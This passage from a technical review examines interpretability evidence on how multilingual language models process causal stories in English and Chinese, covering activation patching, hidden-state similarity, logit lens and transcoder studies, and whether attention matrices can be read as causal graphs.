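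Path patching, a variant of activation patching that follows the connections between components, showed that the heads also had similar functions. In both languages, some heads detected the repeated name, others reduced attention to it, and a third group copied the remaining name. Zhang and colleagues found similar circuits even in two separate models, one trained on English and the other on Chinese. Similar processing in two languages therefore doesn't require training one model on both, and the task itself may favour a particular solution.

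Their second task involves a difference between the languages. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", English needs "walked", but the Chinese verb stays the same. Zhang and colleagues removed parts of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct and observed how the ranking of possible next words changed:

| Part removed | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **Three heads that copy the verb** | The past-tense verb drops by 142 places. | Verbs drop by 202 places. |
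| **Two past-tense heads** | The past-tense verb hardly moves, but the present-tense form rises by 83 places. | The right verb rises by about 5 places. |
| **Late feed-forward layers** | The right verb comes first in 18% of cases, down from 58%. | The right verb comes first in 24% of cases, down from 25%. |

The model needs the copying heads in both languages, while the other parts matter mainly in English. It ranks the right Chinese verb first only about a quarter of the time, so the Chinese results come from a task it often fails. The past-tense heads also promote Chinese verbs with 了, which marks a completed action, even though these heads are seldom active in the Chinese task.

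Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, found a similar pattern in 29 languages. They patched heads between prompts with different pronouns, such as "I" and "he", and mapped how much each head restored the right verb form. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59. The maps were less similar when one of the languages compared was Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, whose verbs don't. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the first group when the verb needed an "-s" ("he speaks") than when it didn't ("I speak").

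Languages seem to share heads when they require the same operation. But the low similarity for Chinese doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese uses different heads for verbs. The correct verb form is the same after both pronouns, so patching has little to restore, and the resulting map may be mostly noise.

Gidi and colleagues also found that heads shared by two languages distribute their attention similarly, with a score of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they divided the attention into only three parts (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and about 70% of it goes to the last part. The average distributions for languages with and without verb agreement, which they describe as clearly different, would score about 0.97 or higher on the usual measures of similarity.

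### One direction in the hidden states

An intervention can also target a feature, such as gender or number, without identifying the heads that process it. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) did this for fifteen languages and four models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They looked for a single direction in the hidden states that controls a grammatical choice in one language, then tested whether it controls the same choice in others.

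Take the prompts "James lied because" and "Mary lied because", which the model should continue with "he" and "she". Let $b$ be the hidden state at some position in the first prompt and $s$ the hidden state at the same position in the second. The intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a,$$

where $a$ is a vector of length 1. It gives $b$ the same value as $s$ along the direction $a$ and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged.

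Suppose hidden states had only two entries, with $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $s = (1, -2)$. The value along $a$ is 2 for $b$ and −1 for $s$. To replace $b$'s value with $s$'s, the intervention subtracts $3a$ from $b$, which gives $(0.2, -1.4)$. Training adjusts $a$ until this replacement makes the model prefer "she" to "he". The subspace the method learns is one-dimensional because $a$ is a single direction.

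Boguraev and colleagues tested three constructions: number agreement between subjects and verbs, the gender of pronouns, and questions like "I know what she saw", where the object has moved to the front of its clause. Directions learned in one language also worked in others, though usually less well. Their effect in the other languages was significantly larger than in two controls, one with unrelated words as answers and one with the other constructions.

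Boguraev and colleagues found that transfer weakened as the languages became less similar in syntax, in all three constructions and at every position where they tested this. But languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and related words, and the data can't separate these influences. Transfer between languages with different scripts still exceeded the controls, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

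The method acts on hidden states, which combine the output of many heads and feed-forward layers. Even if a direction works in both English and Chinese, different heads could have written the information in each language. These results are therefore evidence of a shared representation, but they don't show whether the heads are shared.

Chinese appears only in the pronoun test, whose sentences contain 因为 ("because"). One pair of prompts says "Mr He laughed because" and "Mrs Yuan laughed because", and the model has to continue with 他 ("he") or 她 ("she"). This may be the closest anyone has come to intervening on causal sentences in several languages. But the intervention changes only the pronoun's gender, and the model could choose the right pronoun without representing which event caused the other. The result also shows that the hidden state at "because" contains information unrelated to causes.

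### From facts and grammar to causal chains

A BICAUSE story states both links in the text, from toaster to bread and from bread to aroma, and the model has to select one of the events mentioned. In this respect, the task is closer to choosing between "Susan" and "Mary" than to answering the factual questions. Those questions also chain two links, such as Anna Faris to the United States to Washington, but the model has to recall both from training.

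The shared circuit for the naming task may therefore be a better guide, at least for the heads that copy the answer, but it is unlikely to cover everything. In GPT-2 medium, Miao and Kan found that circuits for relations between clauses shared only about 20 connections with the indirect-object circuit, although patching that circuit alone recovered much of the behaviour.

The grammar studies suggest that differences between languages would appear where their sentences require different operations. In BICAUSE, they would most likely appear at the connectives, because the English stories have no equivalent of 就 in the second clause and the reversed stories join the clauses differently. A reasonable but untested guess is that English and Chinese share the heads that copy the final effect but differ more in the heads that use the connectives.

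Even if the guess is right, the attention differences in BICAUSE would still have more than one possible explanation. The same heads could attend to different clauses in Chinese and English, as Sun and colleagues' example suggests, or heads specific to Chinese could add attention unrelated to the answer. The summed scores would look the same in both cases, and neither case would show that the model reasons about causes differently in the two languages.

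A direct test could reuse the pair "Lina laughed, so Omar smiled" and "Lina laughed, because Omar smiled", with matching Chinese sentences using 所以 and 因为. Each prompt would ask for the name of the person whose action was the cause. The names could stay in Latin letters, as in Kim and colleagues' prompts, so that the possible answers are the same in both languages. Researchers could patch every head in each language and compare which heads affect the answer. They would also need to repeat the patching with a non-causal contrast, such as "before" and "after", to rule out heads that matter for any pair of clauses.

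Researchers could then copy a head's output from the English "because" sentence into the Chinese 所以 sentence. If the answer changed from "Lina" to "Omar", the head might be carrying either the causal role or just the name "Omar". If the Chinese answer still changed to "Omar" when the English sentence used different names, the head couldn't simply have copied the name. It could still be carrying an instruction to choose the second person mentioned, so some of the English sentences would have to put the cause first by beginning with "because".

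## Whether hidden states converge across languages

A model could attend to a story differently in two languages and still take the same information from it. Wang and colleagues argue that when Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answers correctly, its hidden states converge on a shared understanding of the causal chain, whatever the language or clause order. Their measurements don't establish this, because the hidden states could be similar for several other reasons. Studies of other models have found that languages share much of their processing in the middle layers, but the evidence is mostly about word meanings and facts, not about which event caused which.

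### The similarity test on BICAUSE

Wang and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of each chain, after every layer. This token can attend to the whole chain, so its hidden state could combine information about all three events. They compare the vectors $u$ and $v$ from two versions of a story by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

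which depends on the angle between the vectors and not on their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues include a pair only if the model answered both versions correctly.

They plot four comparisons and describe two of them individually:

| Versions compared | Last verbs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **English and Chinese, forward** | "spreads" and 扩散 ("spread") | Highest similarity in most layers |
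| **English and Chinese, reversed** | "heats" and 加热 ("heat") | Not described |
| **English, forward and reversed** | "spreads" and "heats" | Not described |
| **Chinese, forward and reversed** | 扩散 and 加热 | Lowest similarity in the middle layers |

In the final layers, all four reach relatively high values. Wang and colleagues infer that the model forms "functionally equivalent causal representations" once it has completed the reasoning task.

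The chain ends before the question begins, so the causal mask prevents the question from affecting the hidden state at the end of the chain. The vectors therefore reflect what the model has stored about the story before it processes the question, not the result of answering it.

The test also doesn't connect the hidden states to the attention differences between the languages. Those differences are small when averaged over heads, so later layers may have had little divergence to undo. A simple check would be to see whether the stories with the largest attention differences also have the least similar hidden states.

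### Which token the vectors come from

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the last token is the final verb or the full stop after it. If it is the verb, the English–Chinese comparisons pair a word with its translation, while the forward–reversed comparisons pair two different words. That alone could make English–Chinese similarity the highest. It wouldn't explain why forward–reversed similarity is lower in Chinese than in English, unless the tokenizer splits some of the Chinese verbs.

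If the last token is the full stop, the bias is in the opposite direction, toward similarity within a language. Forward and reversed versions in one language would end with the same token, so their vectors would be identical before the first layer and probably similar for several layers after it, while English and Chinese full stops are different tokens. The scale on the published plot has no mark above 0.8, which suggests that the vectors come from the verb rather than the full stop.

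*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of factual questions, shows the effect of a shared last token. Its prompts all end with the equivalent of "The answer is:". In LLaMA2, the colon is usually a separate token, and similarity between English and most other languages is high from the earliest layers. Chinese and Japanese are exceptions because their prompts use a different colon character.

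Adding the same neutral phrase to the end of every BICAUSE chain, translated for the Chinese versions, would remove the difference between "spreads" and "heats". Similarity in the early layers would then be uninformative, but any differences that developed in later layers would be easier to interpret.

### Similarity between unrelated texts

Even unrelated texts can have very similar hidden states, because a model's vectors tend to occupy a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second entries are opposites. If every text has a first entry of about 10, that entry does not help distinguish one text from another.

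As with the SVCCA scores, the remedy is to use a baseline of unrelated pairs. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity between sentences that weren't translations of each other. The translations were more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers.

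Each English story in BICAUSE can be paired with 399 mismatched Chinese stories, so the same correction would need no new data. It would also remove any similarity due to the shared sentence frame.

### Correct and incorrect answers

To link convergence to success, Wang and colleagues would need to show that the vectors are less similar when the model fails, but they leave those cases out. The curves also describe different sets of stories. Based on the accuracy figures, the Chinese forward–reversed comparison covers between 272 and 307 of the 400 stories, and the forward English–Chinese comparison covers between 329 and 364.

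In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tasks other than causal reasoning. They took questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English and divided them by whether it also answered correctly in another language. For each question, they checked whether the hidden states for the two language versions were more similar than those for mismatched texts. Questions answered correctly in both languages were better aligned in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

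None of those eight involved XCOPA, the cause-and-effect benchmark. The XCOPA comparison covered only Italian and Thai, with 500 questions in each, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Ravisankar and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states affect the answers. They took 148 reading questions that the model got wrong in Italian and replaced one hidden state with the one from the English version. At layer 14 of 32, replacing the state at the next-to-last token corrected 68.9% of the answers. A control replacement, taken from an unrelated English question with the same answer letter, corrected 41.2 percentage points fewer. The middle layers therefore hold information specific to the question that helps determine the answer.

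Even so, similar middle layers don't guarantee a correct answer. LLaMA2 answers "Berlin" when asked in Chinese for the capital of West Germany. Wang, Adel and colleagues find that in errors like this, the correct answer in English (here "Bonn") often ranks first in the middle-to-upper layers, before the wrong answer in the other language overtakes it near the final layer. If Qwen's errors on BICAUSE arise the same way, its middle layers could be just as similar across languages for the stories it gets wrong as for the ones it gets right.

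### Shared middle layers and English

Much of the work on shared processing uses the logit lens. Normally, a model converts only its final hidden state into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a hidden state from an earlier layer, which shows the tokens that state is closest to.

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues decoded word predictions from the layers of Llama-2 as it did simple tasks such as translating or repeating a word. The middle layers favoured English words even when the prompt and answer were in another language, and the predictions switched to that language only near the end. Ravisankar and colleagues describe this result as suggesting a space of abstract concepts that lies closer to English than to other languages, rather than a literal translation into English.

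Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary text. They gave 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia to Llama-3 and compared the probability of the next Chinese word with that of its English translation. The English word was more likely from about layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese when the text was English. In BLOOM, whose training data are more balanced, the middle layers were not clearly closer to either language, but the hidden states of translations were still more similar than those of unrelated sentences.

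The bias towards English seems to come from the training data. Wang and colleagues didn't use the logit lens, so we don't know which language, if either, Qwen's middle layers favour on BICAUSE.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), Schut, Gal and Farquhar studied whole sentences written by models. For each word, they checked whether its English equivalent appeared in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it did for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41% in Aya-23-35B, the most multilingual of their four models. Nouns and verbs often passed through English, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, function words such as determiners and prepositions seldom did.

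Schut and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector to their hidden states to push the generated text towards a topic. Vectors made from English sentences worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. They argue that the space must therefore be centred on English, because vectors from every language should work equally well in a universal space.

Wu and colleagues interpret a similar experiment differently. A vector made from the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Llama-3's Chinese text about as well as one made from Chinese words, which they take as evidence of a shared space. Both experiments imply some sharing, because otherwise English vectors wouldn't steer Chinese text at all. The advantage for English may arise because a model that has read far more English represents the topic more precisely in English, which would give a cleaner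 vector even if the space itself isn't English.

### Evidence from cross-layer transcoders

The logit lens can describe a hidden state only in terms of words in the vocabulary, a limit that cross-layer transcoders avoid. A transcoder is a second network trained to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward parts using units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature computed from the hidden state at one layer can contribute to the output of several later layers. Researchers can examine which texts activate each feature and trace how it influences the prediction.

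Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. For each feature $f$, they worked out the share $p_l(f)$ of its activations that came from each language $l$, and calculated a multilingual score:

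$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f).$$

A feature scores 1 if it responds equally often to all five languages, 0.43 if it responds equally often to English and Chinese but to no other language, and 0 if it responds only to Chinese.

The average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end with every mixture of training data. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.2-1B. It also appeared in a model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English, where the score peaked in layers 5–6. This is strong evidence that shared middle layers don't depend on English.

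Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the late layers that were active on 50–100% of the tokens in a single language. When they switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the second language rose sharply in the model's ranking, though the right word usually came first only after further changes. These features evidently help determine which language the model writes in.

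Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a similar result for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the model's middle layers were largely independent of language, while English features dominated the early and output layers.

Neither a high score nor a shared feature proves a shared meaning, since a feature that detects full stops could score close to 1. Harrasse and colleagues also hold the attention weights fixed when they trace one feature's effect on another, so their diagrams can't show whether different attention patterns lead to the same features.

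### Why the final layers seem to disagree

On BICAUSE, hidden states become more similar across languages in the final layers, while the other studies find that processing becomes more language-specific there. Wang and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues to support the rise, but both place the shared processing earlier in the model. Wang, Adel and colleagues used the same measure, but found that the similarity between English and other languages peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers, then fell from layer 28 of 32 in LLaMA2 and from layer 19 of 24 in BLOOM-560M.

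The likely explanation is what the model has to predict next. In the final layer, the hidden state at the last token determines the prediction of the next token. The prompt "What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:" requires "Ottawa" in English and 渥太华 in Chinese, so the hidden states have to separate. After a BICAUSE chain, the next token is probably punctuation, a line break or the start of the question, all of which can be predicted without understanding the story.

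This would explain the rise between forward and reversed order best, since both versions lead to the same next token. English and Chinese full stops are different tokens, but the model may well represent them similarly at the output. Wu and colleagues also noticed that models trained mostly on English tended to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence. To avoid this, they added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, after each sentence.

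Comparing mismatched stories would test the explanation. If the hidden states for the English toaster story and a Chinese story about melting ice become as similar in the final layers as those for matched stories, the rise in similarity does not depend on the particular causal chain.

Researchers could also move the measurement to the end of "the final result is", where the next word should be "aroma" in English and 香气 in Chinese. If similarity in the final layers depends on the predicted word, the hidden states for the forward and reversed versions in each language should stay similar in those layers, while those for English and Chinese should become less similar. High similarity in the middle layers at this position would be better evidence of a shared answer than the published rise in similarity.

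### Shared events or a shared causal relation

Two hidden states can be similar because both record the same events, even if neither records which event caused which. A model that stored only an unordered list of the events in the toaster story could produce similar vectors for all four versions.

Wu and colleagues studied a related problem in English by comparing the hidden states for sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with those for a formal notation of who sold what to whom. As a baseline, they swapped the two names in the notation, which changed the roles but not the words. The correct notation was closer to the sentence, although BLOOM did little better than chance. Hidden states can therefore record roles as well as words, at least for the participants in a single event.

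Wang, Adel and colleagues separated the type of question from its content. At around layer 9 in LLaMA2, a question about Canada's capital was still almost as similar to a question about Spain's capital in another language as to its own translation. The hidden states for questions about other subjects, such as a country's official language, had already become less similar. The model seemed to process the kind of fact requested before retrieving the answer, and to do so similarly across languages.

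The equivalent test for BICAUSE would compare an English causal chain with two sets of Chinese texts about other events, one causal and one only sequential. Greater similarity to the causal set would suggest a shared representation of causation in general, or at least of the words that mark it.

The closest existing evidence on relations between sentences is about entailment, where one sentence follows from another. In *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference* (2026), Ramos Fernandez trained probes on hidden states in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese. The probes transferred best between languages in the middle layers, with Japanese as an outlier. They also detected entailment in the Japanese hidden states of Olmo 3, a mostly English model that did badly when asked about entailment directly.

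However, the probes may have relied partly on repeated words. In the English data, the two sentences share 61% of their words on average when one entails the other, and 36% when they are unrelated in meaning. A probe could use word overlap as a cue in any language.

Causal relations may also be shared across languages less than events are. In Schut and colleagues' experiments, models often represented nouns and verbs in English before writing them in another language, but in the examples given, they didn't do this with words for "and". If 因为 ("because") behaves like the words for "and", a model could represent events in a common form but handle the link between them separately in each language. Schut and colleagues don't report results for causal connectives, and they studied the words a model writes, not those it reads.

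A direct test could start with the English sentence "Omar smiled, because Lina laughed" and compare it with two Chinese sentences:

| Chinese sentence, in translation | Connective | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| **"Lina laughed, so Omar smiled"** | 所以, unlike the English | Lina's laugh, as in the English |
| **"Lina laughed, because Omar smiled"** | 因为, as in the English | Omar's smile, unlike the English |

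Both Chinese sentences describe the same two events in the same order. The English sentence should be closer to the first if the hidden states mainly record the causal relation, and closer to the second if they mainly record the connective. Both predictions should reverse if the English sentence is instead "Omar smiled, so Lina laughed". That reversal would rule out a general tendency for one of the Chinese sentences to be closer to English.

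## Whether an attention matrix can be read as a causal graph

Some theorists argue that attention encodes causal structure. Some have derived a causal graph (a set of arrows from causes to effects) from a trained model's attention weights, and others have proved that training can encode a hidden graph in those weights. In both cases, the graph represents how the tokens in a sequence depend on each other. When a sentence states an effect before its cause, the arrows between its tokens can point the opposite way to the arrows between the events it describes.

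### Structural equation models

A structural equation model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and an independent disturbance. In the toaster story, let $X_1$ be the toaster's heat, $X_2$ how toasted the bread is and $X_3$ the strength of the aroma. With invented numbers, the model could be

$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = X_1 + U_2, \qquad X_3 = 0.5\,X_2 + U_3.$$

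The disturbances $U$ cover everything else, such as the thickness of the bread. The equations have a direction. Making the toaster one unit hotter strengthens the aroma by 0.5, but spraying perfume in the kitchen doesn't toast the bread.

In matrix form, the model is $X = GX + U$, where $G$ contains the direct effects. Solving for $X$ gives $X = (I-G)^{-1}U$, with

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&0\\ 1&0&0\\ 0&0.5&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I-G)^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\ 1&1&0\\ 0.5&0.5&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

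The second matrix contains total effects, added up over every path. The 0.5 in its bottom left corner is the toaster's effect on the aroma. $G$ has a zero there because the whole effect passes through the bread.

The toaster's heat and the aroma are therefore correlated, but the correlation disappears among equally toasted slices. Statisticians call the two variables conditionally independent given how toasted the slice is. Causal discovery algorithms look for such independences in data and infer which causal graphs could have produced them.

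### From attention to a graph

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, noticed that an attention head has the same form. Its output is $Z = AV$, where $A$ is the attention matrix and $V$ contains the value vectors. They match $A$ with the total effects, $V$ with the disturbances and $Z$ with the variables. If the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and vary equally, the covariance of the outputs is

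$$C = AA^\top.$$

Take this invented attention matrix for the three verbs:

| | heats | toasts | spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **heats** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **toasts** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **spreads** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each entry of $C$ is the dot product of two rows. Dividing by the square roots of the diagonal entries gives correlations of 0.707 for "heats" and "toasts", 0.577 for "toasts" and "spreads", and 0.408 for "heats" and "spreads". The partial correlation of tokens $i$ and $j$, with token $k$ held fixed, is

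$$r_{ij\cdot k} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{ik}\,r_{jk}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ik}^2)(1-r_{jk}^2)}}.$$

For "heats" and "spreads" with "toasts" held fixed, the numerator is 0.408 − 0.707 × 0.577 = 0.

The search starts with a link between every pair of tokens and removes a link when some partial correlation is close enough to zero. Here it removes the link between "heats" and "spreads", even though "spreads" attends to "heats" with a weight of 0.25. The remaining links, heats – toasts – spreads, are the right ones for the toaster story.

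The links don't have arrows yet, because the same correlations would fit a chain from "heats" to "spreads", a chain in the opposite direction, or "toasts" as the cause of both others. The search can add arrows when two independent tokens become dependent once a third is held fixed, which happens when the third is their common effect. For example, rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass. Knowing whether it rained doesn't normally help you tell whether the sprinkler was on, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on.

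Rohekar and colleagues apply this method to the last attention layer and treat earlier layers as working out the context. They prove that the true graph is among those that fit the correlations, under these assumptions:

- A structural equation model generated each sequence, with the tokens as its variables. Each sequence can have its own model.
- The transformer trained on such sequences, and its final output for each token identifies that token.
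- Each variable is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed, and the data contain no independences that the graph doesn't imply.
- The search algorithm is sound. Errors in the transformer's predictions can also produce errors in the graph.

The step to $C = AA^\top$ is questionable too. Rohekar and colleagues justify it with the central limit theorem, but that theorem describes the distribution of sums and doesn't imply that different tokens' values are uncorrelated. If the value matrix projected hidden states in random directions, the covariance of two tokens' values would be proportional to the dot product of their hidden states. Hidden states tend to point in similar directions, so this dot product is usually far from zero. Attention sinks also conflict with the assumption of equal variance, because their value vectors are often unusually short.

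Attention weights are also never negative. If they measure total effects, no token can have a negative total effect on another, so an attention matrix read this way cannot represent causes that prevent something.

### Tests on reviews and films

Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to explain predictions by BERT, which has no causal mask. Given a film review that the model classified as positive or negative, they looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changed the classification. They compared their method with two that choose words by attention weight, the second of which keeps a word only if it narrows the gap to the next-best prediction. These are the average numbers of words needed, from 25,000 reviews of each length:

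| Length in tokens | Attention only | Attention, with the extra check | Causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| **30** | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| **40** | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| **60** | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

In one negative review, the graph method picked "bad" and "but", while the others picked "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema".

They also used films from each person's viewing history to explain a similar model's recommendations. The graph method needed fewer films for an explanation than the attention-only method in about 25% of cases and more in 10%. Removing the films it chose also tended to produce a new recommendation from nearer the top of the original list, so its explanations were more specific to the first recommendation.

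The removed words and films affect the predictions, because the search stops only when the prediction changes, but neither experiment checks whether the graph's arrows are right. The graph method tries small sets before larger ones, whereas the attention methods add one item at a time, so some of the graph method's advantage could come from its more thorough search. Running the same search on a random graph would show how much the links contribute.

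### Extending the method to generative models

*LVLM-Interpret* (2024) applies the method to a model that answers questions about pictures. In one illustration, it draws a graph of the tokens that influenced "yellow" in the answer "The man's shirt is yellow".

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, adapted the theory to GPT models, which have a causal mask. They divide each row of the attention matrix by the weight the token gives itself:

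$$D^{-1}A = (I-G)^{-1},$$

where $D$ contains the diagonal of $A$. For the three verbs, the rows become (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), exactly the total effects in the toaster model. Because of the mask, the search can take the order of the tokens as given, and it never draws an arrow from a later token to an earlier one.

The formula produces a graph from any masked attention matrix, whether or not the model has learned anything. If a head spreads its attention evenly, every entry of $D^{-1}A$ on or below the diagonal is 1. Solving for $G$ then gives an effect of 1 from each token to the next and no other effects. This graph looks like a causal chain in word order, even though the head has no preference for any word.

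The researchers tested the theory on models trained to predict moves in Othello and chess. They gave the models games made of random legal moves and scored how clearly the independence tests separated linked moves from unlinked ones. The models predicted legal moves more often when this score was high. With all the tests, the Othello model's score was significantly higher for legal than for illegal predictions after 15–22 moves. With raw attention alone, the difference was significant only after 20 moves. Removing the heads with the lowest scores did less damage than removing those with the highest.

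This is better evidence than the film reviews provide that the graph reflects something the model uses. But the main tests check whether clearer graphs go with legal next moves, so they don't measure how many arrows are correct. In a game, the tokens are events in the order they happened, so the mask rules out only arrows that would run backwards in time. A story can report events in any order, so the mask can also rule out correct arrows.

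### A proof that training can find a hidden graph

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) tested whether training would recover a known graph. Each sequence consists of symbols, such as letters, and a hidden graph specifies which earlier position, if any, each position depends on. For example, the fourth letter might always depend on the second. The graph stays the same throughout training, but each sequence has a new table of probabilities for each letter given the letter it depends on. The last letter is random, and the model has to predict the next letter, which depends on it.

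A transformer with two attention layers can solve the task in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent, the position it depends on, and copies the letter there.
2. In the second layer, the last position attends to every position whose parent has the same letter as the last position.
3. The model averages the letters at those positions. If the last letter is A, and earlier As led to B, B and C, it predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3.

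Nichani and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution. At the end of training, each position that has a parent places an attention weight of at least $1 - O(1/T)$ on that parent, where $T$ is the sequence length. In a long sequence, nearly all of the position's attention therefore goes to its parent.

The proof relies on a parent carrying more information about a position than more distant ancestors do. If there are only two letters and each position copies its parent's letter 90% of the time, it matches its grandparent's letter only 82% of the time. Nichani and colleagues show that the training signal for the first layer favours the most informative earlier position, so attention to the parent grows fastest.

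The proof needs strong assumptions:

- Each position has at most one parent, which always comes earlier.
- The graph is the same for every sequence.
- The model has no feed-forward parts, and most of its parameters are fixed at zero.
- Training adjusts the first layer, then the second.
- Every letter can follow from every other, and the sequences are long enough to estimate the probabilities.

The first layer learns to attend by position, regardless of the letters. In BICAUSE, a head like this would attend to the same positions in forward and reversed stories, as the word-position explanation predicts.

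Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for several parents per position. The proof relies on a special training objective that makes different heads find different parents, so it doesn't cover ordinary next-token prediction. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) argues that a fixed graph is unlike language, where the relation between the same two words can change with context. In its task, each letter depends on the one a certain number of places back, and the model has to infer that number from the sequence. Transformers with three attention layers learned to do this, but two layers weren't enough.

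### Direct causes or total effects

Rohekar and colleagues treat attention weights in the last layer as total effects, while in Nichani and colleagues' model, attention weights in the first layer show direct causes. Both theories can be right because they describe different layers, but the same matrix gives different graphs under the two readings.

Suppose a head encodes the toaster chain as in Nichani and colleagues' work, with rows that round to (1, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.9, 0.1). The formulas above give "heats" and "spreads" a correlation of about 0, which becomes −0.99 when "toasts" is held fixed. This is the pattern of a common effect, so the method for unmasked models would label both the toaster and the aroma as causes of the toasting.

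Evidence from other kinds of data suggests that attention tracks direct causes, at least in one model. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (2026) studies a model that predicts a missing column in a table. In layers 10–11, attention from the target column distinguished its direct causes from other columns almost perfectly. Attention also rose with the strength of the direct effect, but it correlated negatively with the total effect in every layer. The attention weights didn't show whether a cause raised or lowered the target.

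Attention is often a poor guide to causal structure, even when the tokens follow the order of events. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to forecast simulated time series. They recovered the causal graph well from gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each input. Raw attention was much more accurate in one-layer models than in deep ones, where it revealed little. Deep models mix tokens in their hidden states, which is a problem for any method that reads the last layer as a map of the original words.

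*seq2cause* (Math, 2026) found something similar in simulated sequences with 1,000 event types. Graphs based on BERT's attention scored about 50% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false links. A method that tests how each event changes a model's predictions scored 91%.

### Dependent words and causally linked events

In "Aroma spreads, due to bread toasts", the toasting causes the aroma, but in a graph from a masked model, any arrow between the two verbs has to run from "spreads" to "toasts".

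The arrow from the first clause to the second can still correctly describe the text. If the sentence began "Smoke spreads", a writer would be more likely to continue with "due to bread burns". Changing the first clause changes what probably comes next, just as changing the toaster's heat changes the bread. But the arrow does not describe what happens in the kitchen, where adding an aroma has no effect on the bread.

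The theorems don't close this gap, because they are about the process that generated the tokens. For the reversed sentence, that process includes the writer's choice to mention the aroma first. The writer's knowledge of what happened may also be a hidden common cause of both clauses, in which case neither word causes the other. Rohekar and colleagues' method allows for hidden causes, but finding one here wouldn't show which event caused the other. They acknowledge that a graph over tokens may have no causal meaning, and suggest using it then only to reason about independence.

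*LLM Cannot Discover Causality* makes a related argument about prediction. A language model builds up the probability of a text in word order, whereas a structural model does so from causes to effects. For two clauses $x$ and $y$,

$$P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y),$$

so a model can predict the text perfectly in either order without representing which event is the cause.

The two graphs also have different nodes. The token graph has separate nodes for "bread", "toasts", "due", "to" and the comma. It might link "spreads" to "toasts" only through "due", which isn't an event.

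A graph of dependencies between words can be useful without a causal interpretation. Diffusion language models can fill in several gaps at once, and *DAPD* (2026) uses attention to decide which words to choose together. It treats words with little attention between them as nearly independent, so the method needs only the links between words, not their direction.

### What translations should show

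If a method recovers the events' causal graph, it should give the same graph, heats → toasts → spreads, for all four versions of a BICAUSE story. A method that follows the mask can give this graph only for the forward versions, so agreement between forward English and forward Chinese is not evidence that the method has recovered the event graph. The useful comparison is between translations with different clause orders, such as reversed English and forward Chinese.

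Ignoring the direction of the arrows wouldn't make BICAUSE a good test, because the bread is in the middle of both the causal chain and the sentence, whichever order the story uses. Even a head that spreads its attention evenly would produce the right links.

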